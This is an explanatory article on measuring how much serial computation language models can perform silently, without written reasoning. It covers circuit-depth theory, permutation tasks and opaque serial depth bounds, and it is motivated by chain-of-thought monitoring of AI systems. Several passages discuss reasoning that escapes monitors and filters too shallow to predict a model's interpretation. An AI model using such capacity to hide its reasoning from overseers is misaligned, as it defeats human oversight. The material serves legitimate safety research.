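# Measuring how much serial computation language models can perform on hidden inputs

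## What serial computation on hidden inputs means

Serial computation is work whose steps have to happen in order because each step needs the result of the one before. A large language model can write the steps out as text and build on what it has written, or it can carry them out internally, in the arithmetic that produces the next word, where people can't simply read them. Researchers test how much serial computation a model can do internally by asking questions with hidden inputs. A hidden input is a value that the answer depends on but that the prompt does not state in usable form, so the model has to decode, recall or compute it first.

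Much of the interest in this comes from people who supervise AI systems. Companies monitor their models' written reasoning to catch unwanted actions, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, but this monitoring misses any reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### One pass through the network

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers of a neural network called a transformer. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions by mixing into each token's vector some content from the earlier tokens that are relevant to it. A feedforward network then does the heavy arithmetic on each position separately. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks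 Compute* points out that this second step can run on every token at once, which is why engineers can spread a transformer's training over many processors.

Each layer uses a shortcut connection to add its output to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Layer 12 can use anything that layers 1 to 11 have added to the stream, but layer 5 can't use what layer 12 adds, because layer 5 runs first.

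A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that each state inside the network draws only on the layer below, so information can travel at most L steps in a model with L layers. Attention can retrieve something from a hundred pages back in one step, but that step still uses up a layer. A longer prompt therefore allows more parallel computation but doesn't add serial steps.

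A model can get around the limit by writing a token. After a pass produces a token, software appends it to the text, and the next pass takes it in at layer 1. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in a standard transformer, this is the only way for results from late layers to reach early ones. Later passes can also use vectors computed in earlier passes, but each layer still draws only on the layer below, so these vectors don't carry late-layer results back to early layers. The reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer is called its chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at Google showed in 2022 that asking models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them.

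Each token a model writes allows one more pass through all the layers, but the token carries little information into that pass. The residual stream at one position typically holds thousands of numbers, while a token is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary, or about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries.

### Work that a crowd can share

Suppose someone has to add a thousand numbers and has plenty of helpers. Five hundred people add two numbers each, half as many add the results in pairs, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds. Now suppose the job is to follow a thousand forwarding addresses, where a note at each house gives the address of the next. Helpers can't speed this up, because nobody can go to the third house until somebody has read the note at the second.

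In the story, however, a crowd big enough to visit every house in the city at once could copy all the notes and combine them into longer and longer jumps. A test of serial work has to rule out parallel methods like this, and it is easy to miss one.

Computer scientists make the distinction exact with circuit depth. They break a computation into simple operations, each feeding the next, and arrange them so that the longest path from input to output is as short as possible. The length of that path is the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as the minimum serial work that a function needs when parallel work is unlimited, since with one processor for every operation, the running time is proportional to the depth. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, which is why adding a thousand numbers takes ten rounds. A forward pass can do many operations in each round, but its number of rounds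 is fixed. Theorists have identified tasks that, on standard assumptions, need more rounds than any fixed number once the input is large enough.

### Three ways to hide a value

One way to hide an input is to encode it with a cipher. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave models words in shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In rot-13, which shifts letters by 13 places, "stay" becomes "fgnl". If a model has to give the opposite of the word encoded as "fgnl" and may write nothing else, the hidden input is "stay". Decoding alone requires little serial computation, because each letter decodes independently and the network can work on all four at once. Answering a question about the decoded word, such as what its opposite is, requires more serial computation because the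 model has to decode the word first.

Applying a function repeatedly requires no knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt might contain a table in which 3 leads to 7, 7 leads to 1, 1 leads to 5 and 5 leads to 2, and a request to apply the table four times, starting from 3. The answer is 2, and the hidden inputs are 7, 1 and 5. These numbers all appear in the prompt, but it takes two lookups to find out that 1 is the third entry to look up.

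The remaining family uses chains of facts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives this example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The hidden input is 86, Nikola Tesla's age at death, and the answer is radon. A hop is one lookup or inference in a chain where each step after the first needs the previous step's result. The Tesla question has two hops, and the table question has four. Researchers call the unstated item in the middle of a two-hop question the bridge entity, even when it is a number, as it is here.

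A question can have several hidden inputs without requiring several hops in sequence. Greenblatt also asked models for sums, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Neither of these two hidden values depends on the other, so a model can recall both in parallel and then add them. Models did better at adding N recalled facts than at following a chain of N hops, as one would expect if doing steps in order is the hard part. But the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had predicted, so recalling several facts at once has its own difficulties.

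A model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, which skips the intended steps. For example, the question "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" is meant to take two hops, finding the president and then his birthday. But texts introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president so often that a model can treat the phrase almost as another spelling of his name, and Greenblatt counts the question as closer to one hop than two. Prabhakar and colleagues found evidence of a shortcut in shift ciphers. GPT-4's accuracy jumped at a shift of exactly 13, even when the model wrote out its reasoning, although 13 requires the most counting of any shift if one can count in either direction. They interpret the jump as a sign of memorization, because rot-13 is by far the most common shift on the internet. A correct answer is evidence of serial steps only to the extent that the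 tester has ruled out shortcuts.

### Permitted depth, ability and ordinary use

"How many steps can this model take without writing?" may refer to any of three quantities, and public arguments tend to slide between them.

One is the depth that an architecture permits, which is the longest path of computation between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that a developer can determine before training begins, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. In a standard transformer, it is proportional to the number of layers. Designers can raise it without adding layers by building a looped transformer, which, as Kahn describes it, sends its data through the same block of layers several times without writing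 anything in between. One small model that Raschka describes runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per token.

Permitted depth is the maximum number of steps a trained model can perform, but the model may perform far fewer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts by fine-tuning, which is extra training on a finished model. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. A lack of layers probably doesn't explain this failure because, as Greenblatt notes, models are much better at combining facts from their original training. How a model learned the facts seems to matter a good deal.

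Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, separated the two requirements by training small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. A network with enough layers for four hops can therefore still fail to learn them if it is trained on too little data.

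Tests can also underestimate ability. Greenblatt raised the scores of several models by repeating the question or adding meaningless tokens after it. A failure on one prompt therefore shows that the model did not take the steps on that prompt, but is somewhat weaker evidence that it could not.

What a model can compute silently may differ from what it does silently in ordinary use. When free to write, a model that could manage three hops silently may write out each one. It may also write a long derivation of an answer that its layers had already reached. Researchers dispute how often that happens; He and colleagues describe a debate over whether written chains contribute to the computation or are largely decorative. A test that forbids writing cannot resolve this, because it removes the model's choice between working silently and writing out its steps. Reading the chain is not enough on its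 own either, since the text may leave out what the layers did. Behavior in ordinary use is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, and the one that a company monitoring its own models would most like to have.

The argument in September 2026 over OpenAI's model Astra involved all three. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model appeared to do less of its thinking out loud, which concerns ordinary use. The same article quoted Greenblatt's impression that Astra could solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", which concerns ability. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to calm the alarm by saying that Astra's permitted depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. These statements are compatible. If all of them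 are right, ability has grown much faster than permitted depth, and Pachocki's comparison is about the architecture, while much of the worry was about the trained model.

We measure depth in layers or elementary operations and ability in hops. Simple division can't convert one into the other, because a hop may take several layers in one model and fewer in another.

### How the capacity grows, and who can keep up with it

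One question this raises is how the capacity for silent serial work will scale as developers build better models. There are signs that it follows how well a model predicts text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some changes of architecture and also with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A LessWrong post of December 2026, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation with perplexity. Developers already try to improve text prediction, so if the relation holds, models will gain silent capacity even when nobody intends it and the architecture doesn't change. Capacity would rise slowly if it instead followed permitted depth, which Sheffield and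 colleagues find has grown only slowly across openly released models in recent years.

The other question is whether a system that uses less computation than the model can predict how the model will interpret an input. A company might put a small, fast filter in front of a large model, for example. When a message contains "fgnl", the filter has to work out that it means "stay" or guess. If the large model's reading depends on six steps in order and the filter can take only three, making the filter wider doesn't help, just as adding helpers didn't help with the forwarding addresses. The filter must either use a shortcut or be allowed to write out intermediate steps.

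He and colleagues prove a limit of this general kind. On sufficiently serial tasks, no fixed-depth computation can even approximately produce the chain of thought of a model that succeeds by writing one. But that result compares a fixed-depth imitator with a model that writes as much as it needs. When the large model interprets a message silently, in a single forward pass, it is also a fixed-depth computation. The filter then has perhaps ten layers to the model's eighty, and the theorem does not establish how much more the model can compute with the other seventy.

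## Choosing tasks that cannot be solved in parallel

A function on the numbers 0 to 7 might send 0 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, and 4 back to 0. Four lookups from 0 go through 3, 6 and 1 and end at 5. This task doesn't require four serial steps, because a network can reach 5 in two rounds. In the first round, it works out where two lookups lead from all eight numbers at once, so 0 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 5. In the second round, it does the same with the new table and gets a table of four-step jumps, whose entry for 0 is 5. Each further round doubles the length of the jumps, so ten rounds give jumps of 1,024 steps.

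Another weakness of the function is that its eight numbers form a single cycle. Eight lookups lead back to the start, so only the remainder after dividing the number of lookups by eight matters. Raising the number of lookups from 4 to 1,003 would therefore make the task easier, because 1,003 lookups end in the same place as 3.

Ideally, a tester would show that a task has no such shortcut before running any model. Theorists can show this for some tasks, under assumptions that most of them believe but nobody has proved.

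### Merging steps by doubling

Computer scientists call this kind of task pointer chasing. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version on a string of letters. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a, and the previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The nearest b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

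They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can do k hops, so six layers are enough for 16. They also trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, and each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. Models with four layers learned 4 hops, those with five learned 8, and those with six learned 16. Attention patterns in the trained models closely matched the intermediate jumps in the proof, so ordinary training can produce the doubling method.

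Networks of moderate width probably can't do much better than doubling. Sanford and colleagues show that a faster method would contradict a well-known conjecture about large groups of computers with limited memory. According to the conjecture, such a group can't tell one ring of points from two rings half its size unless the number of communication rounds grows with the logarithm of the ring's size. Pointer chasing therefore requires serial computation, but much less than one step per pointer.

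Each round of doubling has to look up every entry in the table instead of just one. A language model's attention reaches only backward, so if a prompt prints the table in numerical order, the position that holds "0 leads to 3" can't fetch "3 leads to 6", which comes later. This problem doesn't arise in the letter task, where every hop points backward. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses doubling to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, but its construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space and some attention heads that can look forward. An ordinary prompt provides much less working space, so doubling is probably a bigger threat to tests with small tables than to tests with large ones.

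Chains of facts may be harder to shorten, because the table is stored in the model's weights and a model would have to combine facts about every person or place to use doubling. This would fit the finding by Yao and colleagues that the layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, but they note that nobody had proved that plain multi-hop questions require this growth. The nearest proof, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), covers a harder task in which each function takes the previous result and a second value, which the prompt supplies only at the end. A merged table would need an entry for every possible second value, so a tester can make merging harder by adding such values.

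### Shallow circuits

Theorists use Boolean circuits to rule out every parallel method, including those a tester hasn't thought of. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is, as before, the length of its longest path. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

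TC⁰ is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth, a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n, and threshold gates that can read any number of inputs. Because each gate can read any number of inputs, a fixed number of layers can add any quantity of numbers, whereas the helpers who added in pairs needed more rounds for more numbers. Multiplication, division and sorting are also in TC⁰.

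Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single forward pass of a fixed transformer is also in TC⁰ if each number has on the order of log n bits. A layer multiplies, divides and sums numbers across positions, and at this precision constant-depth threshold circuits can do each of these operations. The number of operations per layer and the number of layers are both fixed, so the total depth is constant. They suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

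No transformer can therefore solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass at every input length. But it is hard to prove that a given problem is outside TC⁰. The usual candidates come from NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have only two inputs but whose depth may grow with log n. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, but no one has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC¹ in a single pass at every input length.

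### How a written chain adds depth

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, using one token per gate. For each gate, attention fetches the two inputs from the prompt or earlier tokens, and the feedforward network computes the output. The model then writes that output as a token, so it can use its full depth again for the next gate.

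The chain of thought has to grow with the input for this to help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

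A chain that grows only with log n adds almost nothing to what a model can compute, and Li and colleagues explain why. If the input has 1,000 symbols and the chain has ten yes-or-no tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A wide circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written, so it never has to produce the tokens in order.

Xu and Sato (2026) show in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that a model needs tokens in proportion to a circuit's size but loops in proportion to its depth, because each loop can compute a whole level in parallel. For example, a balanced tree that combines 128 items in pairs has 127 operations on seven levels. A model would need on the order of 127 tokens to write out the computation, but on the order of seven loops to do it silently.

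### The ceiling of a task

Being outside TC⁰ is a weak guarantee for someone who measures accuracy. It means that a shallow circuit must fail on some inputs, but these could be so rare that a model without a chain scores 99.9%. He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Formally, for constants d and s,

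shallowₙ(d, s) = max over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

where C ranges over circuits with a depth of at most d and at most nˢ gates, x is a random input of length n, and y(x) is the right answer. The circuits may also use random bits. It is necessary to fix d and s first, because at any single length a large enough circuit could simply store all the answers.

They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

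- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit family gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin as inputs grow, so that every shallow method fails on a real share of the questions.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is the guessing rate, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

Their Necessity theorem applies the ceiling to trained models. If we replace a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, such as filler tokens or repetitions of the question, the model's accuracy can be no higher than the ceiling. The model may have run thousands of passes to write the original chain, but the answer no longer depends on them. It depends only on a first stage that produces the replacement from the question and a second that runs a single forward pass on the question and the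 replacement. Both stages are shallow circuits, and two shallow circuits stacked together are still a shallow circuit. This argument holds regardless of how the developer trained the model.

The theorem only sets an upper limit. If that limit is 1 for a task, the theorem is consistent with a model keeping all its accuracy without the chain or losing all of it.

### Multiplying permutations

The standard example of a maximally serial task uses rearrangements of five objects, called permutations. The model is given a list of permutations and must find the single permutation that has the same effect as doing them all in order. The order matters. If p moves the first object to third place and q moves the third object to fifth place, then doing p and then q turns ABCDE into BCDEA, while doing q and then p turns it into BDAEC. A model that can write would record the running product, which is the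 combined permutation so far, after each item.

A group is a set of such operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse. Mathematicians call the task the word problem of the group. The order of the operations matters here, but this alone doesn't make the task hard. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. The product of a list is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a circuit that can count them can rule out half of the 120 possible answers and guess among the other 60. He and colleagues generalize this. If a map to a simpler group preserves multiplication, and a shallow circuit can multiply in the simpler group, the circuit can compute part of the answer there and guess the rest.

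The 60 even permutations of five objects form a group called A₅. Any map from A₅ to another group that preserves products either keeps all the information about an element or discards all of it. The table compares A₅ with three other groups on long lists of randomly chosen elements. The last two ceilings in the table assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

| Group | Elements | Guessing rate | What a shallow circuit can compute | Ceiling |
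|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ | the numbers 0 to 59, added modulo 60 | 1/60 | the whole sum | 1 |
| A₄ × Z₅ | an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5 | 1/60 | the whole product | 1 |
| S₅ | all permutations of five objects | 1/120 | whether the product is even or odd | about 1/60 |
| A₅ | even permutations of five objects | 1/60 | nothing that beats guessing | about 1/60 |

The lack of a map rules out only one type of shortcut. To rule out all of them, theorists use a 1980s result by David Barrington, who showed how to rewrite any problem in NC¹ as a product of permutations in A₅. A shallow circuit that always computed the product correctly could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, contradicting the conjecture that shallow circuits cannot do so.

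The remaining step is to show that a shallow circuit can't do better than guessing on random lists. He and colleagues take this from a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola and also give their own proof. To disguise any list g₁, …, gₙ, choose random permutations h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The disguised list is completely random, but neighboring h's cancel in the product, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer. If a circuit beat guessing on random lists by even a small margin, one could run it on many disguised copies in parallel, undo the disguises and work out the right answer from the tally. This shallow method would work on every list, which would contradict the conjecture.

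The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of group. If nearly all the lists contain at most three non-identity permutations, a shallow circuit can pick those out by counting and multiply them. The ceiling is then close to 1, even though the task still uses A₅ and is inherently serial.

A₅ is also less serial than it may appear, because a model can multiply neighboring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and finish 128 permutations in seven rounds. A model that finds the product of 128 permutations without writing out intermediate results has therefore shown something closer to seven sequential steps than 127. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on this task and found that 95% accuracy on n permutations required roughly 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers, or about five more layers each time the list doubled in length. Doubling the width of a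 six-layer model let it handle only about seven more permutations.

### Tests on trained models

He and colleagues trained small transformers on all four groups, with lists of 8 to 128 elements. Four-layer models that learned to write out the running product as a chain of steps solved A₅ perfectly at every length. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and fell to chance without them.

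The theorem predicts these drops, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because models that had learned to write chains also fell to chance on Z₆₀, where the ceiling is 1. These models had learned to read the answer from their chains, and training had never required them to find it another way.

Models trained to answer without a chain are more informative. Their training gave the correct running product as a target at every position. At length 128 they kept full accuracy on Z₆₀ and were at chance on A₅. On S₅, the models from all eight training runs learned whether the product was even or odd and guessed the rest, which gives the predicted accuracy of 1 in 60. On A₄ × Z₅ they scored only 1/4, although the ceiling is 1. They had learned the part of the product that can be found by counting, but training had not produced a circuit for the rest.

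Without a chain of thought, deeper models could track more permutations on A₅, from about 8 with two layers to about 30 with four and 110 with eight. But models trained only on the final answer learned nothing on any of the four groups and couldn't even add eight numbers modulo 60, so a poor result from a model trained this way has little to do with depth.

The same problem affects an experiment that He and colleagues present as evidence that chains must grow with the input. They trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth one, and all of them performed at chance. But a chain with every second product still grows with the input, and multiplying two permutations per token should be well within the depth of a model that can track 30 in one pass. Training is a more likely cause of the failure than a lack of depth.

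They also gave the A₅ task to openly available Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing the permutations as rotations of an object. The prompt included a table of where each rotation leads from each orientation. When it could write out its reasoning, the largest model got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without written reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations.

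The ceiling is a poor explanation for this drop, because four rotations take only four lookups and these models have dozens of layers. He and colleagues also expected almost no drop on Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅, but they report that the models fell just as far on those groups. The result shows that these models couldn't do the task silently in this format, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible for any model of their depth.

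Mathematics benchmarks are further still from the theory, since nobody knows their ceilings. The researchers tested three models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and tested Qwen3-32B on two years of AIME, an American high school contest. They let each model reason, replaced its chain with filler and forced an immediate answer. This cost the models 0.52 to 0.60 of accuracy on MATH-500, and it cost Qwen3-32B 0.69 and 0.82 on the two AIME sets. (An accuracy of 1 means that every answer is right.)

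These models clearly relied on what they had written. He and colleagues describe the 0.13 to 0.33 that remained on MATH-500 as the part that the models solve without any serial computation. That is too strong, because a pass through dozens of layers is itself serial, and the remaining part is what the models could solve within such a pass. The largest model retained the most, so the losses are weak evidence of how the far stronger models of late 2026 would do.

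### Short inputs and rounded numbers

All these limits are asymptotic. They guarantee that a model with a fixed number of layers fails once the input is long enough, but they don't determine that length. Merrill and Sabharwal noted this in 2022. In 2025 they estimated that a 32-layer transformer has enough depth to imitate a finite automaton on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and an 80-layer one on inputs of up to about 440,000. A finite automaton can multiply permutations in A₅, so with the right weights an 80-layer model could multiply hundreds of thousands of them in a single pass, and no test of practical length would reach its limit.

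If a task is maximally serial, no constant-depth method will solve it at every length. That fact alone doesn't show how many steps a particular model has taken on a list of 20 items. To determine that, a tester needs the number of rounds that the best parallel method takes at that length, which is five for 20 permutations.

The limits also depend on how precisely a model stores its numbers. The result that a forward pass lies in TC⁰ assumes about log n bits per number, which is enough to count items across the whole input. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. Li and colleagues showed that with a fixed number of bits, and rounding after every addition, a forward pass falls into a smaller class called AC⁰, which has no threshold gates. They left open whether the TC⁰ limit holds when numbers have log n bits and also an exponent, as floating-point numbers do. Rounding after each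 addition makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and the usual proof assumes that the order doesn't matter.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. How serial it is depends heavily on numerical precision. With a fixed number of bits per number, parity is maximally serial, and theorists have proved this without relying on a conjecture. With log n bits, a shallow circuit can solve it by counting. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained with running targets solved parity without a chain in 15 of 18 runs, on lists of up to 256 bits. At the lengths people test, parity is a counting task, so success on it is not evidence of serial steps.

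## Calculating how much depth a model has

Multiplying 20 permutations takes five rounds, but to interpret a model's success, a tester also needs to know how many rounds the model has available. Counting layers gives only a rough answer because a layer isn't a standard unit. Attention involves more steps in order than a plain matrix multiplication, and an engineer could reasonably count a normalization step, which rescales a vector, as a layer or as part of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring opaque serial depth, which is the number of elementary operations on the longest path between readable points.

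### From gates to opaque serial depth

The circuits carry real numbers instead of bits, all at the same fixed precision, and each gate counts as one step. A gate can combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It can also apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

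The depth of a network that computes a function f is then

Depth(f) = min over C of (max over P of Length(P)),

where C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P ranges over the paths from C's inputs to its outputs. In other words, it is the longest path in the shallowest circuit that does the job.

The circuit's size must grow no faster than some power of the number of weights in the network. Without that limit, even a very long computation would count as shallow, because a circuit could look up the answer in a giant table.

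Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the computation a language model does to write a text as one large circuit, in which each token feeds into every later forward pass. They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation that starts and ends at marked points without going through another one. If every token is readable, a model that writes 10,000 tokens has the same opaque serial depth as its last forward pass alone.

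There is no exact test of what counts as readable, but two rough ones have been suggested. One is to check whether someone who sees only the values at a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded. If it rewarded values for imitating human text, they probably mean what they seem to mean, but any other incentive weakens that argument.

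Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. But any circuit that computes the network gives an upper bound, and the network's own arithmetic is such a circuit once we break its long sums into pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
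- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps), and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Width has little effect on it. If each hidden layer were 250 times as wide, with 1,000 neurons, each of the two sums would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would rise only to 25.

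### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. One layer of the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, has a depth of

45 + 7 log₂ D + 2 log₂ H + log₂ F + 2 log₂ T,

with each logarithm rounded up. Each logarithm is the cost of a sum. Seven sums run over the model's width D, which is 5,376. Two run over H, the 128 numbers that each attention head works with, and one runs over F, the 21,504 neurons of the feedforward network. The last two run over T, the number of tokens that attention can look back on. The other 45 steps are operations on single numbers or pairs.

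In 52 of the model's 62 layers, attention reaches back over only the most recent 1,024 tokens, so each of those layers has a depth of 185. The other ten can look at the whole context and have a depth of 165 + 2 log₂ T. Reading a token in and choosing the next one adds 52. The total is

52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

or 11,662 at the model's full context of 128,000 tokens.

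Context length has little effect on depth because only ten layers depend on it, and their depth grows only with its logarithm. Each doubling of the context adds 20 steps, so going from about 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds 140, just over 1% of the total.

| Model | Layers | Bound for context length T | Bound at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
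| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth per layer ranges only from 173 to 188 steps, so counting layers would have given nearly the same ranking and ratios for models built this similarly.

A hand calculation can take hours to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates bounds in a few seconds, but for these models its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. The program follows the code as written, so it misses ways to reduce depth, such as adding a constant in the middle of a long sum instead of afterward.

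### Depth by architecture

The same method works for designs that nobody has built at scale. The table below shows the growth rates it gives for a model with L layers, width D and a context of T tokens. The example column uses L = 60, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072 and ignores constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
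| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | about 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning, K steps | K × L × (log T + log D) | 1.74 million for K = 1,000 |

A recurrent network carries a vector from each token to the next, so a chain of unreadable steps can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If people can't read these vectors, each step adds the depth of another full pass. If a model can also save vectors and reload them in later sessions, L, T and D don't limit its depth.

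Some recurrent designs are much shallower than the table suggests. Mamba's vector updates, for example, are simple enough that a circuit can merge many of them in parallel, much as it can multiply permutations in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count only a logarithmic increase in depth for Mamba, even though it usually runs one token at a time.

The evidence on how mixture-of-experts designs affect depth is less clear. In these models, each layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a 28-layer model of this type that uses about 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for each token. They calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that the design probably reduces depth. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, because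 Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and they measured it at a far longer context. It seems safer to say that experts let developers add weights without adding layers.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 models and got the opposite result. The bound was 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion. They explain that the program counts a step that sorts tokens by expert. The model does this only for efficiency and later undoes it, so the sorting adds no real depth.

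### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a stricter rule for what counts as readable. It calls the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. To count as readable, a point in the computation must meet these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, by imitating existing examples.
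- Developers haven't added outputs whose meaning the model didn't learn that way, such as extra tokens with no assigned meaning.
- Developers haven't changed the model to treat the outputs as some other type of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.
- Training hasn't sent gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, back through the outputs as if they were ordinary internal values.

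These rules depend only on how developers build and train a model, so the tokens in a chain of thought still count as readable even if ordinary reinforcement learning makes them unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want companies to be able to calculate a model's depth before training it.

They also change the gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

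NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 that they get from a detailed calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model was 4,490. The difference comes mostly from bookkeeping: the more flexible gates can do several operations at once, and Sheffield and colleagues also run normalization in parallel with other work. Two depth figures are comparable only if the same rules produced both. For models with secret architectures, they recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

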